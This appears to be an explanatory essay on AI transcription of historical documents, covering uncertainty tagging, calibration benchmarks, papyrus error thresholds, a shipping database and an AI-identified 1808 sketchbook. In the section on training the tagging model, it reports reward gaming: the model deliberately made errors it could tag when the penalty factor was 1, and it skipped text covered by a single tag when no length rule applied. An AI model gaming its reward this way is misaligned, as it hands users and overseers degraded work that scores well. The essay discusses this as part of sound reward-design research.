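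In *TabletVLM*, Cheng, Lu and Anderson (2026) trained a small model to transcribe cuneiform tablets from about 2100 to 2000 BC. Published transcriptions of these tablets have formal marks for damage, which the researchers reduced to two tokens for the model to write, one for illegible signs and one for gaps. These tokens make up 5.65% and 0.16% of the test transcriptions, respectively. The main score, a sign error rate of 30.0%, excludes both. Another score includes them but pools them with the marks for new lines and columns, which are more than twice as common. The token for illegible signs also covers legible signs that the researchers' software could not convert to Unicode. Neither score therefore measures how well the model marks what an editor could not read.

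### Why accuracy training rewards guessing

Suppose a model gives *May* a probability of 40% for the blotted month, and the page originally had *May*. If the model writes *[?]*, it always gets three characters wrong. If it writes *May* in every such case, it gets none wrong 40% of the time and at most three wrong otherwise, for an average of at most 1.8. Guessing never scores worse than admitting doubt and sometimes scores better, so training that rewards only accuracy teaches a model to guess.

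In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model for optical character recognition (OCR), the machine reading of text, to keep its guesses but tag the ones likely to be wrong. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, whether a word needs a tag depends on the model's transcription rather than on how the page looks. If the model can complete a blurred word correctly from the context, the word should have no tag.

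This makes tagging a test of error detection, like flagging words with low confidence scores. F1 combines its precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier output *Paid Mr Barlow for 12 barrels on 3 May 1734*, the words *Barlow* and *1734* are wrong. If the model tags *Barlow* and *barrels*, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Tagging only *Barlow* raises precision to 1 and F1 to 0.67. Tagging all ten words gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so F1 is 0.33. With no tags, F1 is zero.

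### How the training worked

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. They ran it on damaged images, compared its output with the correct text and put tags around its mistakes. They then fine-tuned the model on its own tagged output, mixed with correct transcriptions so that it would not learn to repeat the mistakes. Without this step, the model produced almost no useful tags after the later training, and its F1 stayed at about 0.01.

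In the next stage, the model produced several transcriptions of each image. A program scored them, and training made the better ones more likely. With *e* for the share of the text that is wrong, the reward is

reward = (1 − *e*) + 0.9 × *e* × *F*

Here *F* is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

*F* = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

For a passage of 50 words in which the model gets ten wrong, the reward works out as follows:

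| Words tagged | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.80 |
| All 50 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Five wrong and five right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Exactly the ten wrong ones | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Tagging nothing and tagging everything both get a much lower reward than accurate tagging. The factor of 0.9 is meant to stop the model from deliberately making mistakes that it could easily tag. Even with perfect tags, the reward is 1 − 0.1*e*, so it falls as errors increase. When the researchers replaced 0.9 with 1, F1 rose to 0.811, but word accuracy fell to 76.7% because the model made errors deliberately.

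The safeguard is incomplete when the tags are imperfect. In the third row, misreading one of the five correct words that have a tag would raise the reward from 0.890 to 0.896. A model that can tell the word is right would score slightly higher by removing the tag instead, which would raise the reward to 0.898.

Another rule discourages skipping text. Missing words next to a tag count as tagged, so a model could skip a paragraph and cover the gap with one tag. The program therefore halves the second part of the reward if the output's length differs too much from the reference's. Without this rule, the model shortened its output, and F1 fell to 0.577.

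### Results on Blur-OCR

The test, Blur-OCR, has 2,048 images of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The researchers damaged the images with noise, blur, low resolution, background textures and covered patches. They used another 107,520 such images for training. The table gives word-level results from Paper Notes.

| System | F1 for tags | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
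| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 83.9% |
| Five models, doubt taken from their disagreement | 0.491 | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, doubt taken from token entropy | 0.410 | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 73.4% |

Training raised F1 well above that of the same model's token entropy, with almost no loss of accuracy. But recall was 0.620, so 38% of the errors had no tag. Together with F1, this implies a precision of about 0.77. In 1,000 words with about 160 errors, the model would tag about 130 words, of which about 100 would be wrong. The other 870 words would still contain about 60 errors, or 7%. A reader could use the tags to decide what to check first but could not assume that the untagged text was right.

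The three commercial models scored lower than they would have by tagging every word, which would have given them an F1 of about 0.3 to 0.4. Their low scores could mean that they used very few tags or that they put them in the wrong places. For example, if all of Gemini's tags were right, its F1 of 0.163 would mean that it tagged about 9% of its errors. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and unlike the trained model, they had not been trained on images damaged in the same way. The comparison shows that training can improve tagging, but it is little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

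### Confidence stated as a number

A user can also ask a model how confident it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100%. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested this on questions about images, videos, facts and mathematics, but not on transcription. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the question sets.

| Model | General image questions: accuracy | ECE | Visual mathematics: accuracy | ECE |
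|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The published calibration curves fit this assumption for most of the models. If it holds for GPT-4.1, the model's average stated confidence was about 97% on both sets, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on one than on the other. Stated confidence that changes so little with difficulty is of little use to a person deciding which pages to check.

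OpenAI's o3 did much better. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the way it was trained to reason with images, for example by working on parts of a picture before it answers. It is unclear whether such training would help with handwriting, since Humphries and Leddy found that more reasoning made Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions worse.

Two other results from Xuan and colleagues are more relevant to transcription. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3, when the whole question was inside the image and the model had to read it first. Most models were also better calibrated when a problem appeared as text than when the same problem appeared as a picture. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, for example, had an ECE of 0.200 on text and 0.431 on pictures. At least part of this gap probably arises because the models solved fewer of the picture versions but were just as confident.

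### Stated confidence and token probabilities

*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) introduces ConfBench, a benchmark that tests models' confidence in the facts they extract from documents. Most document benchmarks use clean pages, on which good models make too few errors for researchers to measure calibration at low accuracy. ConfBench therefore applies 20 kinds of artificial degradation to a varied set of documents, which gave 1,346 versions and more than 70,000 extracted items to score. The researchers tested four commercial and three open models, and obtained confidence both by prompting the models for it and by calculating it from token probabilities.

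Models ranged from nearly perfectly calibrated to severely overconfident. Within the Claude family, more capable models gave better confidence scores, but across families a model's size was a poor predictor of how good its scores were. Scores were more accurate when the model received text from a separate OCR program along with the image. Correcting each model's scores afterwards improved calibration but did not change which items ranked as doubtful.

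Among the scores based on token probabilities, the probability of an item's first token consistently did better than the mean. This is the opposite of the result for Bengali plot numbers.

Unlike the headline findings of ConfBench, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) ranks stated confidence against token probability, for two small open models on degraded images. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while stated confidence did no better than chance. The same paper cites 2023 research in which stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability for text-only language models. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, warn that the results of such comparisons depend on how researchers set them up.

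Stated confidence may also be least reliable on badly damaged images, where a reader needs it most. *Know What You do not Know* tested three vision-language models and found that more severe image damage made them worse at estimating their own uncertainty.

A model's internal states may contain signs of doubt even when its output shows none. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a program that uses these states to predict when a model will misread text in photographs and videos. The program's decisions about when the model should decline to answer were right about 82% of the time. This supports the idea that training can teach a model to express doubts it currently leaves out. However, the method needs access to the model's internal states, which companies do not normally give to users of commercial models.

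### A blurred page and an unfamiliar script

Nearly all of these tests create doubt by damaging an image. For the long tail, the more common problem may be a sharp photograph of writing that the model has rarely or never seen. Statisticians call uncertainty from information missing in the data aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. More training pages can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot restore letters that a blot has covered.

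The difference matters to an archive because the remedies differ. A better photograph or another copy of the document might make a blurred word readable, but a sharp word in an unfamiliar script needs a reader who knows the script.

Blur also gives a model visible cues, such as soft edges or covered letters, that it could learn to use when deciding which words to tag. This would work well on Blur-OCR, but a clean page in an unfamiliar script has no such cues. Training on artificial damage might even make the model worse at tagging these pages, because it would rarely make mistakes on sharp images of ordinary books and could learn that sharp text needs no tags.

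However, Guan and colleagues placed the tags according to the model's own errors, not the amount of blur, so the model may have learned something more general about when it is likely to be wrong. An unfamiliar letter might also spread the model's token probabilities much as a blurred one does. A test on sharp images of a rare script would show which effect is stronger.

Earlier results suggest that models that show uncertainty about poor images do not reliably show it about unfamiliar scripts. Chodavarapu's model for dating manuscripts became less certain as images grew blurrier but showed little uncertainty about an unfamiliar type of script. Kargaran and colleagues found that when transcribing an unfamiliar script, models often produced text in a more familiar one instead of giving no answer.

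Artificial blur is therefore a reasonable substitute for faded ink, stains and poor scans, though real damage is more varied. Blur does not simulate an unfamiliar script well, so a good score on Blur-OCR or ConfBench would be weak evidence that a model will mark its errors in Khmer or Syriac.

### What has been tried on historical documents

No one seems to have published a test of how well current models mark illegible words in historical handwriting when asked to. The nearest evidence comes from Generative History's follow-up to Humphries and Leddy's test. Of the 33 errors that remained after three models had been compared, about a third involved page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page. The models often recorded the damage differently, for example as *pow[er]*, *pow* or *[illegible]*. An editor could defend any of these, but a scoring program counts only the version in the reference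 transcription as correct.

Other evidence comes from typed or printed documents. On the Uruguayan archive, most models filled an unreadable region with plausible words despite an instruction to mark it. HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* describes Gemini 3, GPT-5 and the Chinese model Doubao as unable to acknowledge uncertainty. That description is based on five newspaper clippings from 1945, which are enough to show that the problem occurs but too few to show how often.

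A model's instructions probably matter a good deal. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* reports that newer and larger models handle odd or ambiguous images better, but tend to follow instructions strictly and often hallucinate as a result. An instruction to transcribe the whole page may therefore lead a model to invent the parts it cannot read.

Some researchers tell models to leave out doubtful text. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025), which deals with historical documents, uses a prompt that instructs the model to omit blurred and incomplete words. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a test on artificially damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. According to *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), this test also requires models to omit fully illegible characters. Such instructions discourage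 models from inventing text but hide the gaps. If the name in the invented account-book line were blurred, a model following this kind of instruction would return *Paid Mr for 12 on 3 1784*, and a reader could not tell how many words were missing or, in some places, that any were.

### A test for doubt in historical handwriting

A suitable test would need pages from several hands, including some in a script that the models read poorly. Two experts would transcribe each page separately and label every word as clear, doubtful or illegible. The reference transcription would keep both readings where the experts disagreed. The pages and transcriptions should be unpublished, so that the models could not have seen them in training.

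The test should include four kinds of passage:

| | Script the model reads well | Script the model reads poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp image | Few marks needed | Lack of knowledge |
| Damaged image | Missing evidence | Both problems |

When a page is naturally damaged, nobody may know what it originally said. Researchers could avoid this problem by covering words on a clear page after experts have read it. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) does something similar with scientific figures, blurring some labels that a capable model could work out from the rest of the figure and others that nobody could recover. In a letter, a capable model could work out *servant* after *I remain your obedient*, but nobody could recover a correspondent's name that appears nowhere else.

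Each model should transcribe every page twice, once with an instruction to mark doubtful and illegible words and once without it. Comparing the two would show whether asking for marks changes the accuracy of the transcription.

The marks would need two scores, because Guan and colleagues use a different rule from editors. If a blot covers *May* and the model correctly supplies it, Guan's rule requires no tag, but an editor would still bracket the word because it is not visible on the page. One score should measure how many of the model's errors are marked. The other should measure how often its marks match the experts', compared with how often the two experts agree with each other. Evaluators should also report the error rate in the unmarked text for each kind of passage, since an average could hide the fact that a model marks every blurred word but no unfamiliar letters.

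Such a test needs many doubtful words. If 5% of the words are doubtful, ten pages of 250 words contain only about 125. If a model marked 60% of those as doubtful, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 51% to 69%, and wider in practice because damage clusters on particular pages. Artificially covering more words would narrow the interval for doubts caused by missing evidence, but only more pages and more hands would narrow it for doubts caused by lack of knowledge.

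## What historical tasks need from a transcription

A historian searching 5,000 letters for mentions of smallpox can work with a poor transcription, provided the word is transcribed correctly in most of the letters that contain it. An editor preparing the same letters for print needs the whole text to be accurate, including the punctuation.

In Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), Farr argues that most people who use archives would benefit from being able to search them. Some recent recognisers, such as Hunyuan OCR, also return the position of each word, so a program can highlight a search result on the page image. Readers can then see at once whether the result is false, but they still can't see which words the search missed. Humphries sets a stricter standard in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, where he considers a transcription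 useful only if its names, dates, places and sums are right.

### Greek papyri with artificial errors

Large collections hold between 1 and 1.5 million excavated fragments of papyrus, and scholars have published less than a tenth of them. Each edition takes weeks or months of work. A rough machine transcription of the rest could help papyrologists choose which fragments to read first, if it were accurate enough for sorting and searching.

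In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel measured how accurate a transcription needs to be. They started with 63,846 published Greek texts and removed everything the editors had added, including restored letters, accents, punctuation and the spaces between words. This left what a recogniser would return if it read every surviving letter correctly and guessed nothing. They then used a program to introduce errors at exact character error rates (CERs) between 1% and 50%. About three-fifths of the errors were substitutions, and the rest were split equally between insertions and deletions. No two errors fell on neighbouring letters.

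The researchers tested four tasks that a papyrologist might want to carry out on an unread fragment:

- telling a document, such as a receipt or a letter, from a literary text
- assigning a document to one of four types, or to one of 16 subtypes such as petitions and private letters
- estimating the date
- finding the texts that contain a particular word, name or phrase

For the first three tasks, they trained four kinds of small model on error-free text and ran them on the damaged versions. This imitates what happens when someone builds a tool from published editions and then uses it on machine output. For search, they compared eight methods on 2,534 queries.

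The two sorting tasks are scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the test set, 3.4% of the texts are literary. A program that called every text a document would be correct for about 97% of them, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.49.

The table gives the highest CER at which each task kept 90% of its score on error-free text. A CER qualified only if the lower end of the 95% interval was above 90%, both at that CER and at every lower CER tested.

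| Task | Average of the models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Document or literary text | 20% | 20% |
| Document type | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Document subtype | 5% | 10% |
| Search, ranked results | 5% | 5% |
| Dating | 3% | 3% |

Documents and literature differ in vocabulary throughout, so a transcription with scattered errors still has plenty of evidence for telling them apart. Errors harm dating the most, perhaps because a date can depend on a few words, such as the name of an emperor.

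The thresholds are relative to each model's performance on error-free text, so date estimates can still be useful above the 3% threshold. On error-free text, the best model's estimates were off by 55 years on average, and keeping 90% of that performance allows an average error of about 61 years. At a CER of 20%, the average error was 97 years, still much better than the 184 years that result from giving every papyrus the same middle date. Repushko and Chepel add that a first sorting into the Ptolemaic, Roman and Byzantine periods only requires dates accurate to within about 150 years. The model may be a bigger obstacle than transcription errors, since it assigned about a third of the documents to the wrong century even when the text had no errors.

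### Short fragments and short queries

Short fragments limited every task more than moderate error rates did. A text of 500 letters with a CER of 20% has about 250 intact sequences of three letters, while a perfect transcription of a 50-letter fragment has only 48. For document type, the best model tolerated a CER of 15% on texts of 100 letters or more, but only 3% on shorter ones. Of the published texts with any surviving letters, 44% have fewer than 100 letters, and unpublished fragments are probably even shorter.

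Missing lines did less harm to the document-type score than one might expect. Dropping 30% of the lines reduced it by about as much as a CER of 10%. Missing lines do more harm to search, because nobody can find a phrase in a line that the recogniser skipped.

In search, queries of 10 to 12 letters tolerated a CER of 20%, compared with 3% for queries of three to six letters. If each letter has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a ten-letter phrase is transcribed correctly only about one time in ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so a search for exact matches will usually miss it. A program that also accepts near matches can still find it, because few other passages come within two letters of it. This works less well for short words, because a four-letter word with one wrong letter resembles many others.

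The search method also made a large difference. BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, was perfect on the error-free text the researchers had used to tune it. At a CER of 30%, its recall in the first 20 results was 0.29, compared with 0.51 for a method that ranks texts by how few edits separate them from the query. An archive that compares search methods only on error-free text could therefore choose one that works less well on transcriptions with many errors.

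### The check on 373 papyri

Real recognisers scatter their errors unevenly. To see whether this matters, Repushko and Chepel ran their own recogniser, Anagnostes, on 373 papyri outside its training data. The median CER was 22%. For each papyrus they made five artificial twins, with the same lines and the same number of errors scattered through them. A papyrus and its twins have the same length, date and error rate, so any difference in score must come from the kind of errors or their arrangement.

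The table gives the results for the best model or method in each task. The scores are macro-F1 for the sorting tasks, ordinary F1 for search and the average error in years for dating.

| Task | Error-free text | Real errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document or literary text | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.880 |
| Document type | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.501 |
| Search for exact matches | 1.000 | 0.717 | 0.529 |
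| Dating | 39 years | 66 years | 101 years |

Real errors did less harm in every row, and the gap was largest for document type. The researchers believe this is because real errors come in runs. Three-quarters of Anagnostes's errors were next to another error, and a quarter were in runs of five or more. As a result, 60% of the four-letter sequences in the editions survived in the real output, compared with 37% in the twins.

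In an invented example, a transcription of a 20-letter line has four wrong letters. The line contains 17 overlapping four-letter sequences. If the 4th, 8th, 12th and 16th letters are wrong, only one sequence is fully correct. If letters 9 to 12 are wrong, ten sequences are correct. The CER is 20% in both cases, but the second transcription still has two correct stretches of eight letters.

An experiment with artificial errors supports this explanation. At a CER of 20%, the best document-type model scored 0.828 when the program put substitutions in runs of two to four letters, compared with 0.678 when it scattered them.

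The thresholds in the first table are therefore probably stricter than necessary for output like that of Anagnostes. On papyri with a CER between 20% and 50%, the document-type model kept 93% of its error-free score. Dating kept only 51%, so it remained the most demanding task.

### How far the thresholds apply

The check used one recogniser, and only 44 of the papyri had a CER below 10%. It could not confirm the exact thresholds for dating and document type, which are below that level. The researchers also excluded papyri with a CER of 50% or more and those with very little readable text. They chose these exclusions after seeing their first results, but report that the conclusions are the same when those papyri are included.

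The CER in this study covers letters only. It also excludes lines that Anagnostes missed or read too badly for the program to match with the edition, a median of 11% of the lines on a papyrus. An archive would have to calculate its own CER the same way before comparing it with the thresholds.

Real use would be harder in other ways. Each model had to choose from a given set of types, but an unread papyrus may fit none of them. Unpublished papyri are also often shorter and less well preserved than published ones. The study covers only Greek, though the researchers are repeating it for Coptic.

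The results may not carry over to vision-language models either. Anagnostes worked without a language model, so it was less likely to turn an unclear passage into a familiar phrase. A vision-language model might write a common greeting where the papyrus has something else. A search for that greeting would return a papyrus that does not contain it, and a document-type model might misclassify the papyrus as a letter. Neither the artificial errors nor the Anagnostes output tests for this kind of error.

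### A database of voyages

A papyrologist who uses a poor transcription to sort fragments will later read the interesting fragments themselves. But users of a historical database mostly see totals and maps, and few will check the original pages.

The University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain's vast historic shipping trade* (October 2026) announced a database and interactive map of British merchant shipping from the late sixteenth to the mid-eighteenth century. Its main source is the port books, where customs officials recorded ships, shipmasters, cargoes and routes. The team scanned about 100,000 pages at the National Archives in Kew and trained software to read many officials' handwriting and handle changes in spelling. The database contains hundreds of thousands of voyages. *Shipping, trade, and maritime communities*, which appears to describe the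 same database, gives figures of several hundred thousand images, including customs and tax records, and up to a million voyages.

The lead researcher, Craig Lambert, says the work would have taken years without AI but "still needed manual checking". The announcement gives no error rate and omits how many records people checked, how they chose them and how many mistakes they found.

Other maritime projects have published such details. CLIP's *Transcription protocols, conventions and caveats* describes how volunteers transcribed records of British ships and crews. For one set of ship data, two people typed every entry separately and the project compared the two versions. For other data, a second transcriber checked the first one's work. CLIP estimates its error rate is below 0.5%. The Southampton team could not be expected to match that figure, because the ship data come from a printed register,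 which is much easier to read than a port book.

Transcriptions of the port books, like RISE's extraction tasks, should be judged by whether each fact is right, so a page's CER would not be the best measure. If a voyage has six fields, such as the ship, the master and the cargo, and each is right 98% of the time, only about 89% of voyages will be right in every field (0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89). The share will be somewhat higher if the errors cluster in badly written entries.

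### Which findings errors could change

Some of the project's findings would hold even with a high error rate. Coal appears in more than 101,000 cargo entries, so it would probably still rank first after a few thousand misreadings. In 1696–97, Europe accounted for about 80% of the recorded value of England's overseas trade, and errors that affect European and colonial cargoes equally would hardly change that share.

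Rankings are less reliable when the counts are close. The University of Southampton names ale as the second most common commodity in one passage and malt in another. This may be only a writing error, but systematically misreading one short word as the other could also change their order.

Counts of rare goods are more sensitive to error. If a database has a million cargo entries and the software wrongly reads one in 10,000 as *panther skins*, it will contain 100 false entries. If the port books have 50 real entries for panther skins, two-thirds of the database's 150 entries for them will be false. But rare goods are also quick to check, because a person can compare all 150 entries with the images.

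Accurate totals depend on reading digits correctly. The team counted more than 500,000 imported animal skins in the records for 1696–97. If the software read one entry of 5,000 skins as 50,000, it would add 45,000 to the count, or about 9%. Checking the largest entries would catch most errors of this kind.

Changes over time are the hardest findings to protect from transcription errors. Suppose a port had 1,000 voyages a year throughout the seventeenth century, and the software found 95% of those recorded in one official's clear handwriting but 85% of those recorded in the next official's poor handwriting. The database would show a fall in trade of about 10% that never happened. A single error rate for the whole project would not reveal this. The team would need to check a random sample of pages from each port and period.

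### The anonymous sketchbook

Models can also use what they read as evidence. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Humphries gave the model a problem he expected to be impossible. Yale University's Beinecke Library owns an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings. Most drawings have short captions, but only three have dates. Humphries had spent many hours trying to identify the artist.

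With very little prompting, the model produced a name in 22 minutes. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes the model's reasoning. In his Montreal diary entry for 6 June 1808, the fur trader Joseph Frobisher wrote that the Viscount de Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army, had left for the interior. This fits the sketchbook, which has a drawing of the Chaudière Falls, at present-day Ottawa, dated 8 June.

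An argument like this can depend on a single character. If the model had misread the 8 as a 3, the artist would have seemed to be at the falls before Chabot left Montreal, and the model might have ruled him out.

The model also found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey. The diary survives on microfilm, and the model predicted that it would confirm the attribution. Humphries ordered copies. The dates and places matched those in the sketchbook, and the handwriting looked the same. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot wrote that he had arrived at Fort St Joseph and made a sketch, and he described the view that appears in Yale's book.

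This is strong evidence. The model named Chabot before anyone had compared the diary with the sketchbook, so it could not have fitted its answer to the diary. Nobody seems to have suggested Chabot earlier, so the answer was probably not in the training data. The handwriting match is weaker evidence because Humphries made the comparison himself and says he is no expert, according to Geekweek Interia's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026). The entry about the sketch does not depend on the handwriting match.

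The case mainly tests finding and connecting sources. It is not much of a test of handwriting recognition, since the sketchbook contains only short captions and Humphries examined the diary himself. In his own post, Humphries considers it unlikely that a person could have replicated the work. But 凤凰网科技's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026) reports that he said in a later interview with Business Insider that a person could have done it, but would have had to check hundreds of names one by one. Yale had welcomed the finding but had not yet acted on it.

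### What a series of blind cases would add

The sketchbook shows that a model can solve a problem of this kind, but not how often. After one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be as low as about 5%. Published cases are also a poor guide to the rate, because historians have little reason to write about a model that suggests the wrong person.

Humphries gave the same problem to Claude Fable 5.2. Radar Digital reports that the model also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary. The result shows that more than one model can work out the name, but it adds less to the evidence for Chabot because both models probably relied on many of the same sources. Without the diary, Humphries would have had a plausible name but no proof that it was right.

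A better test would use cases whose answers the models could not have seen. A library might choose 20 anonymous manuscripts whose makers its staff can identify from unpublished papers. It would settle the list before testing and report every result. A few historians would work on the same cases for a set time, and the assessors would not know which answers came from a model.

Some of the manuscripts should have a maker who cannot be identified, so that the right response is to leave the question open. A model that always gives a name could do well on the other cases and still waste historians' time, because each wrong name may lead a historian to order copies from an archive. The model should also state its confidence in each name, so that the assessors can check whether it is right more often when its stated confidence is higher.

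If a model identified 14 of 20 makers, the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 48% to 86%, which is wide but far more informative than a single case.

The same test could measure how much the model's success depends on transcription. The model would attempt each case twice, in separate sessions, once with only the page images and once with an expert-checked transcription. If it solved many more cases with the transcription, misreadings would be a major cause of its failures. If the results were similar, most failures would come from the search for sources or from the reasoning.

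### Questions with answers that can be checked

Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists conditions under which current models can be expected to help with a historical problem. Experts should already have identified the problem, and the evidence should be digitised and accessible. The problem should suit the models' strengths, such as working in several languages or searching large bodies of material, and it should help if the solution involves writing code. Breen's most important condition is that someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer, which Breen thinks is a key reason why reasoning models have advanced so much further in mathematics than in the humanities.

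The sketchbook fits the last condition well, but it only partly fits the condition about digitised evidence, because the decisive document, a diary, was on microfilm. The model could find the reference, but a person had to obtain the diary itself.

Breen's own examples differ in how easy they are to check. GPT-6 Astra broke a German military message from July 1941 that had resisted decipherment. Anyone with the right settings can confirm such a solution, because a wrong one produces gibberish. But Frode Weierud, who researches these messages, could not tell where the model had found some of the archival files it cited. The solution can be right even if nobody can retrace the research, but a historian has to find the sources before publishing it.

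In another case, Breen used the same model to identify the French alchemical source of a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. A reader can check the identification by comparing the two texts.

The third example is harder to settle. In the sixteenth century, the occultist John Dee and his assistant Edward Kelley produced a book in what they called an angelic language. GPT-6 Astra concluded that it is almost entirely nonsense syllables and not a code. Breen finds this convincing, but failing to find a code does not prove that there is none. The analysis counted how often characters repeat, so it is sensitive to transcription errors. If the model transcribing the book made strange words more like familiar ones, nonsense would look more like a language.

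Many historical questions can't be settled by a single document like Chabot's diary. For example, historians who ask why England's trade remained centred on Europe while its empire grew have to weigh many partial explanations. A test could still check whether the pages a model cites exist and contain the words it quotes, and whether the model left out a source that contradicts its answer. Historians would have to judge the rest of the answer, and their marks would mean little unless the test also reported how far they agreed with one another.
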